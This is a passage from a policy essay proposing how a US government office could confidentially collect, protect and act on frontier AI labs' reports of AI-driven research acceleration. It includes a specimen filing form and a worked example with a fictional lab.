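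The disadvantage is that readers can remember the figures, as they can in a clean room. Littlejohn needed a website and an iPod to take thousands of tax returns, but he could have memorised a single figure such as a multiplier of 2.4.

| Safeguard | Where it failed | Would it protect a few numbers? |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting only what is needed | EDGAR held real earnings in files meant for testing | Yes, since nobody can steal a figure the agency doesn't have |
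| Narrow access | A contractor could search the tax database, and the oil data spread through Congress | Yes, and it matters more than for large files |
| Limits on copying | Littlejohn got around the IRS's checks | Hardly at all |
| Short retention | CISA kept vetting data after it had stopped collecting them | Only the older figures |
| Secure systems | Hackers got into EDGAR and the chemical system | Yes against hackers, but not against authorised readers |
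| Effective penalties | None applied to Sanders, and CISA's intruder was unknown | Only against people the authorities can identify and punish |

In the tax case, limiting access to fewer people would have helped most. A tax agency has to give many employees access, but three might be enough to process filings from five labs. Logs of who opened each filing would also help, because a leak would have few suspects. The oil case shows the limit of this approach, since Congress can give more people access with one request. If Congress received the information in closed sessions, members would at least have no file to post.

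Deleting old filings gives limited protection, because the newest figures are usually the most valuable and the agency has to keep those. A rule to delete test files after one day would not have prevented the May 2016 theft, because the hackers took the file within six minutes. Retention limits matter much more for large archives such as CISA's, where each extra year of records increases the number of people and plants that a breach could harm.

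Leaks of small filings are also harder to detect. Littlejohn's leak produced dozens of articles, and the EDGAR thefts left a pattern of suspiciously good trades. A lab that learned a rival's compute plans would have no reason to tell anyone and could act on them without leaving an obvious trace. The known cases therefore probably underrepresent the kind of leak that labs should fear most. AI filings have almost no track record because California's requirement is new.

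### The labs leak too

An agency could fairly reply that the same secrets are already at risk inside the labs. Prosecutors say that before the EDGAR breach, Ieremenko took part in hacking three private newswires and stealing unpublished press releases about hundreds of companies. The traders could therefore get the same kind of information from businesses as from the government.

Confidential information can also leak from AI companies themselves. In 2024 the Justice Department charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with stealing more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI computing systems. The New York Times reported the same year that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details from staff discussions. Researchers who move between labs also take with them an understanding of which methods work, which is worth more to a new employer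 than an acceleration multiplier. Non-disclosure agreements limit what these researchers may say, but their choice of experiments can still reveal some of what they know.

The comparison therefore has to be between the risk with a government filing and the risk without one. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of five labs has a 10% chance each year of leaking its own figures, and that the agency has a 2% chance of leaking everyone's. If these risks are independent, a lab's chance of exposure rises from 10% to 11.8%, because

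$$1 - (0.90 \times 0.98) = 0.118$$

Reporting to the agency would raise the chance that all five labs' figures leak in the same year from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 50. A foreign intelligence service that wanted to compare the whole American industry could then get comparable figures from a single breach of the agency, instead of having to break into five companies and make sense of five sets of definitions.

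The average also hides differences between labs. A lab with excellent security might have only a 1% chance of leaking its own figures, and reporting to the same agency would roughly triple that risk, to about 3%. Reporting would make little difference to a lab that already leaked badly, so the most careful labs would have the best reason to object.

The reply is strongest for the multiplier, because many employees can guess their lab's rate of progress and METR has already published an estimate for Anthropic. It is weaker for compute plans if only a few executives and planners know them, because telling a handful of officials could double the number of people able to leak them.

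## Who should collect the reports, and what would a filing contain?

A small new office with its own secrecy law would probably be the best collector, but Congress would have to create it, and the office could take years to start work. Until then, a federal statistical agency could run a voluntary survey with help from outside AI specialists. CAISI is the obvious candidate because it knows the most about AI, but it can't compel answers, has no permanent head, and has recently moved closer to the White House.

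### Five possible collectors

Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* that CAISI should be the government's central hub for AI expertise, with staff posted inside the labs and a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes expanding CAISI into a stronger body, "CAISI+", that would also coordinate crisis response.

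Both plans would need more money than CAISI has. The Institute for Progress puts its current funding at about $15 million a year, from a $10 million congressional appropriation and part of a loan. It estimates a limited version would need $26 million, and one equipped for all its duties under the administration's AI Action Plan would need $84 million. Fist and colleagues call the larger figure, which would pay for 184 staff, a minimum. The president requested $27 million for fiscal 2027. A House bill would authorise $20 million a year through 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it.

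A reporting programme would cost far less than the $84 million estimate, which covers testing, monitoring and standards rather than a compulsory survey. The Institute for Progress estimates that each technical expert costs the government about $350,000 a year, including overheads, so ten would cost $3.5 million. Auditing one lab each quarter, at $1 million or more per audit, would add at least $4 million. The total would be at least $7.5 million a year, which is still half of CAISI's present budget.

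Money wouldn't solve CAISI's other problems. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the center, now called CAISSI after "Super Intelligence" was added to its name, has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said that its leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute took over temporarily (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026).

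Some people argue that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and money, but it could also make a lab that had quarrelled with the president reluctant to hand over its compute plans. Under Fist and colleagues' proposal, CAISI would also advise on export controls and sign contracts with labs, for instance to subsidise computing for their safety teams, so it would struggle to promise that a lab's figures would never influence those decisions.

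The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, has more money and power. It ran the 2024 pilot survey of AI companies, and it can compel answers under section 705 of the Defense Production Act for as long as that section lasts. Its fiscal 2026 budget is $235 million, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, from Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans, summarises a Senate bill that would provide $414.2 million for the next year. But BIS also investigates companies that break export rules, so a lab would reasonably expect it to use whatever it learned.

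The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), part of the National Science Foundation, sponsors the survey of business research spending that the Census Bureau runs. As a recognised statistical agency, it can make CIPSEA's pledge of secrecy and appoint outside agents. But it has little expertise in frontier AI and can't force a lab to answer without the Census Bureau's help. Its funding is also uncertain. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* notes that the current stopgap expires on 11 December. Statistical agencies can also come under political pressure. In August 2025, President Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after a weak jobs report.

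Congress could instead copy the Treasury's Office of Financial Research, which it created in 2010 after regulators failed to see risks building up across the financial system. That office can subpoena financial companies, and fees on the largest ones pay for it. Its director has a six-year term and can testify to Congress without clearing the testimony with anyone. Staff who have seen confidential data can't work for a financial company for a year afterwards.

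The precedent also shows what could go wrong. The office didn't adopt its first rule for ongoing collection of market data until 2019. The first Trump administration cut the office's staff by about a third, even though fees funded it.

The one-year ban would be hard to apply to AI. FedScoop reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wants CAISI to recruit talented people for "tours of duty". A researcher who came from a lab, read its rivals' filings and then went back would be a serious risk. But many good researchers wouldn't accept a year's ban. An office with five analysts could probably manage with permanent staff, so it should keep the ban.

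A private non-profit such as METR has the expertise but can't compel labs to answer, and METR had two security near-misses in 2026. Such a non-profit would work better as an agent of a statistical agency, with its staff subject to CIPSEA's criminal penalties for disclosing confidential data.

| Collector | Power to compel answers | AI expertise | Secrecy record | Independence | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
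| CAISI | None | High for its size | Short, with no secrecy law of its own | Weak at present | About $15 million |
| BIS | Strong, but due to expire | Moderate | Long, but it also enforces rules | Part of the Commerce Department | $235 million |
| NCSES | Only through the Census Bureau | Low | Long, and backed by CIPSEA | Moderate | Depends on yearly funding |
| New office | Whatever Congress grants | Would have to recruit | None yet | Potentially strong | Fees on labs |
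| Non-profit agent | None | High | Short and mixed | Depends on its funders | Contract or donations |

The quickest start would be a voluntary NCSES survey with a non-profit as its agent. BIS or CAISI could separately collect the few facts that a regulator needs. But one refusal among five labs could spoil the survey's results, and a weak voluntary survey might give Congress an excuse not to create anything better.

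Congress may prefer to use the Commerce Department for everything. As introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act would require labs to send the department confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, much like the summaries California requires. The summaries wouldn't necessarily include figures on acceleration.

### A specimen quarterly filing

The form below assumes that Congress has created the new office and given it the power to unseal a filing in an emergency. "Office" means five named, sworn employees, and "regulator" means a separate agency with its own legal powers. The long baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025, the period METR used for Anthropic. A lab too new to have its own figures for that period would use the average of the older labs' rates.

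| Field | Definition and unit | Baseline | Evidence kept at the lab | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Capability growth | Rise in the best internal model's score on a common index over 12 months, in points | Yearly rise, March 2024 to October 2025 | Test outputs, and the date most researchers got each model | Office |
| 2. Acceleration multiplier | Field 1 divided by its baseline, with a range and the probability that it exceeds 3 | As above | The full calculation | Office |
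| 3. AI's contribution | Percentage of the speed-up due to AI, with a range | As above | The reasoning and interview notes | Office |
| 4. Training compute | Growth over 12 months, as a multiple | As above | Cluster logs and invoices | Office |
| 5. Compute efficiency | Fall over 12 months in the compute needed for a fixed score, as a multiple | As above | Training records | Office |
| 6. Compute shares | Percentage for developing models, internal use and serving customers | A year earlier | Job logs | Office and regulator |
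| 7. Agent-started work | Percentage of research compute used by jobs that AI agents started | A year earlier | Job logs | Office and regulator |
| 8. Capital share | Compute as a percentage of research spending | A year earlier | Audited accounts | Office |
| 9. High-stakes decisions | Number made, and number in which staff adopted an AI's recommendation largely unchanged | Previous quarter | Sign-off forms | Office |
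| 10. Subversion incidents | Number at each level of severity | Previous quarter | Full incident reports | Office and regulator |
| 11. Internal lead | Gap between the best internal and best released models, in index points | Previous quarter | Test outputs | Office |

Most of these fields adapt Chan and colleagues' metrics. Tax rules already define research spending, which should make the capital share easier to compare between labs. The internal lead comes from Fist and colleagues' list of useful disclosures. Officials could use it to gauge how much progress the public couldn't yet see.

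Labs don't report dollar amounts or total compute on the form. They combine pre-training with later training and experiments, because a separate pre-training figure could reveal that a large new model was coming. They report how much efficiency improved but not which techniques improved it. Full incident reports stay at the lab for security. Inspectors could read these details on site.

Fist and colleagues would like to know more, including how much of each company's progress comes from data, algorithms and each stage of training. That breakdown would help officials judge whether a speed-up would last. A sevenfold efficiency gain from a single discovery might not recur, while one from a steady stream of AI-generated ideas probably would. But the breakdown would also be very useful to a rival, so it shouldn't leave the lab.

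The form also omits forecasts because they would be valuable to traders, so it covers only the past. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many of their metrics have the same weakness, and that by the time a trend looks worrying, there may be much less time to act.

### One lab's filing, from submission to publication

Larkspur, a fictional lab, gained 10 index points a year in the baseline period. Its best internal model gained 24 points in the 12 months to 31 March, so the lab's multiplier is 2.4. Larkspur gives a range of 1.7 to 3.2 and a 10% probability that the true figure exceeds 3.

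On 30 April, a Larkspur employee delivers the form by hand, signed by the chief executive. Two analysts enter it into a computer that has never been connected to a network, then check whether the answers fit together. Larkspur reports that its training compute grew fourfold and its efficiency threefold. In the baseline period each had doubled every year, making two doublings a year in all, so these answers imply a multiplier of

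$$\frac{\log_2 4 + \log_2 3}{2} \approx 1.8$$

An analyst visits the lab to ask about the gap between 1.8 and 2.4. Larkspur finds that it had counted efficiency gains in pre-training but left out those in later stages. The correct figure is sevenfold, which gives 2.4.

The analysts also check Larkspur's estimate that AI caused 60% of the speed-up. The multiplier has risen by 1.4, from 1 to 2.4. Faster growth in compute accounts for 0.5 of that, or about 36%, so AI could account for at most about 64%. An answer of 60% is possible but leaves little room for better data or new staff, so the analysts ask for Larkspur's reasoning. (The calculation assumes that compute and efficiency contribute separately, which is only roughly true.)

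The office keeps the signed form in a safe that takes two people to open, and records each opening. Another lab is randomly chosen for that quarter's audit.

The other four labs report 2.1, 1.8, 1.5 and 2.2, so the average is 2.0. On 28 May the office briefs the commerce secretary, the national security adviser and the leaders of two congressional committees. The office tells them the average, that it has risen since the previous quarter, and that no lab is above 3. They don't see any lab's answers and can't leave with notes. This briefing can be more precise than a public statement because the labs don't hear it.

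On 15 June, after the stock market closes, the office publishes its statement. It says that all five labs reported and that their average multiplier for the year to March was between 1.5 and 2.5.

### What happens above the threshold

On 10 August, most of Larkspur's researchers get a new model, and the law requires the lab to recalculate within 10 days. Larkspur's gain over the past 12 months is now 31 points, which gives a multiplier of 3.1. The lab notifies the office immediately instead of waiting for the quarter to end.

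1. The office checks the calculation and asks a judge, in a sealed application, to confirm that the best estimate exceeds 3.
2. The judge gives named staff at the regulator access to the whole filing.
3. Inspectors go to Larkspur within two weeks to find out what changed, whether it will last, and whether the lab's monitoring has kept up.
4. Within another 30 days, the regulator either returns the filing or acts under its own legal powers. Any restriction must rest on what the inspectors found, so that Larkspur can challenge the evidence in court.

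Crossing the threshold leads to an inspection instead of an automatic halt because a reported 3.1 could be well above the true figure. As an alternative to a general slowdown, Fist and colleagues propose that the government respond to a breach by considering ways to move staff and compute from automated research to safety work, defences against AI misuse, or wider use of existing models.

The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill from June 2026, would instead require labs to report any internal model that had shown, unprompted, that it could "materially accelerate or automate" AI research. This avoids arguments about a number, but several labs might already have to report, and a regulator that received reports from every lab would not know which to inspect first.

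If the other four multipliers stayed the same, Larkspur's jump would raise the published average only from 2.0 to about 2.1, which is inside the same band. The law could therefore require the office to announce after 90 days that a lab had crossed the threshold, unless the judge extended the delay. People would probably guess which lab it was, but by then the regulator should have finished its first inspection. A company with public investors might have to tell them sooner.

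### Coverage, timing and renewal

Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act's duties vary with a developer's size, and that one of its sponsors says it focuses only on "the handful of companies" building the most advanced models. A revenue test like California's would be a mistake for acceleration reports, because a company could keep its best models for research and sell almost nothing. A better rule would cover any company that has trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations or spends more than $1 billion a year on research compute.

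The operations test could go out of date quickly. Fist and colleagues say that training efficiency may be improving at least tenfold a year, in which case a model that needs $10^{26}$ operations now would need only $10^{25}$ next year. The spending test should last longer, since labs tend to spend their savings on more research. It might also cover a chip or cloud company that isn't a frontier lab, which would burden the company but help hide the other respondents in the totals. Neither test would cover a foreign lab that the United States couldn't compel to answer.

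Quarterly filing, with a recalculation for each new model, is a better compromise than monthly filing, though it is slow. If the rate of AI progress rose tenfold in a year and a half, as it might, it would double about every five months. The office wouldn't learn of a jump at the start of a quarter for almost four months, counting the 30 days allowed for filing, and by then the rate could have risen by another two-thirds. Monthly filing would shorten the delay, but it would triple the number of deliveries to protect, and a lab often has no new model to measure in a given month. Under quarterly filing, a lab could avoid recalculating by giving a new model to slightly less than half of its researchers, so auditors would have to check the access dates.

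The definitions will also need to change, as Chan and colleagues expect. The office could revise them once a year, with six months' notice, and have labs report under both versions for four quarters. If Larkspur's multiplier was 2.4 under the old index and 2.0 under the new one, the office could multiply later results by 1.2 to continue the old series. But a test can become too easy within months, and advance notice gives labs time to train for its replacement, so the office should be able to replace a single test sooner. Only a new law should change the baseline or the threshold.

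The office should destroy each filing after two years and keep only the industry totals. The law would have to authorize this explicitly, because federal agencies normally need the National Archives' approval to destroy records. Early destruction could protect a lab that lied, since prosecutors generally have five years to charge someone with making a false statement. Labs should therefore have to keep a signed copy of each filing and the supporting evidence for five years. Researchers would still lose the history of individual labs, and a later government might be unable to correct a serious mistake in an old total.

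The programme should expire after five years unless Congress renews it, with an independent review after two. Companies that fought the Line of Business survey held it up in court for about three years, so labs could defeat a three-year programme simply by suing. AI changes quickly, though, and the form may be obsolete well before the five years are up. The secrecy rules and leak penalties should not expire.

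### Sharing with allied governments

The United States and nine other members, including Britain, Japan and the European Union, belong to a network of national AI institutes. Fist and colleagues want the network to cooperate on risk guidelines and on technology for verifying how labs use their chips. Its members could also agree on a common reporting form, so that Britain, for example, could put the same questions to Google DeepMind, which is based in London.

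Sharing the filings themselves would be much riskier. The governments would first have to agree on whether a recipient such as the European Commission could use them for enforcement. They would also need matching rules on public-records requests, onward sharing, destroying the filings and giving notice of a breach. American policy is unclear even on sharing models. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that it isn't clear whether the administration's unpublished framework prevents such sharing. Until governments settle these points, they should exchange only definitions and published totals.
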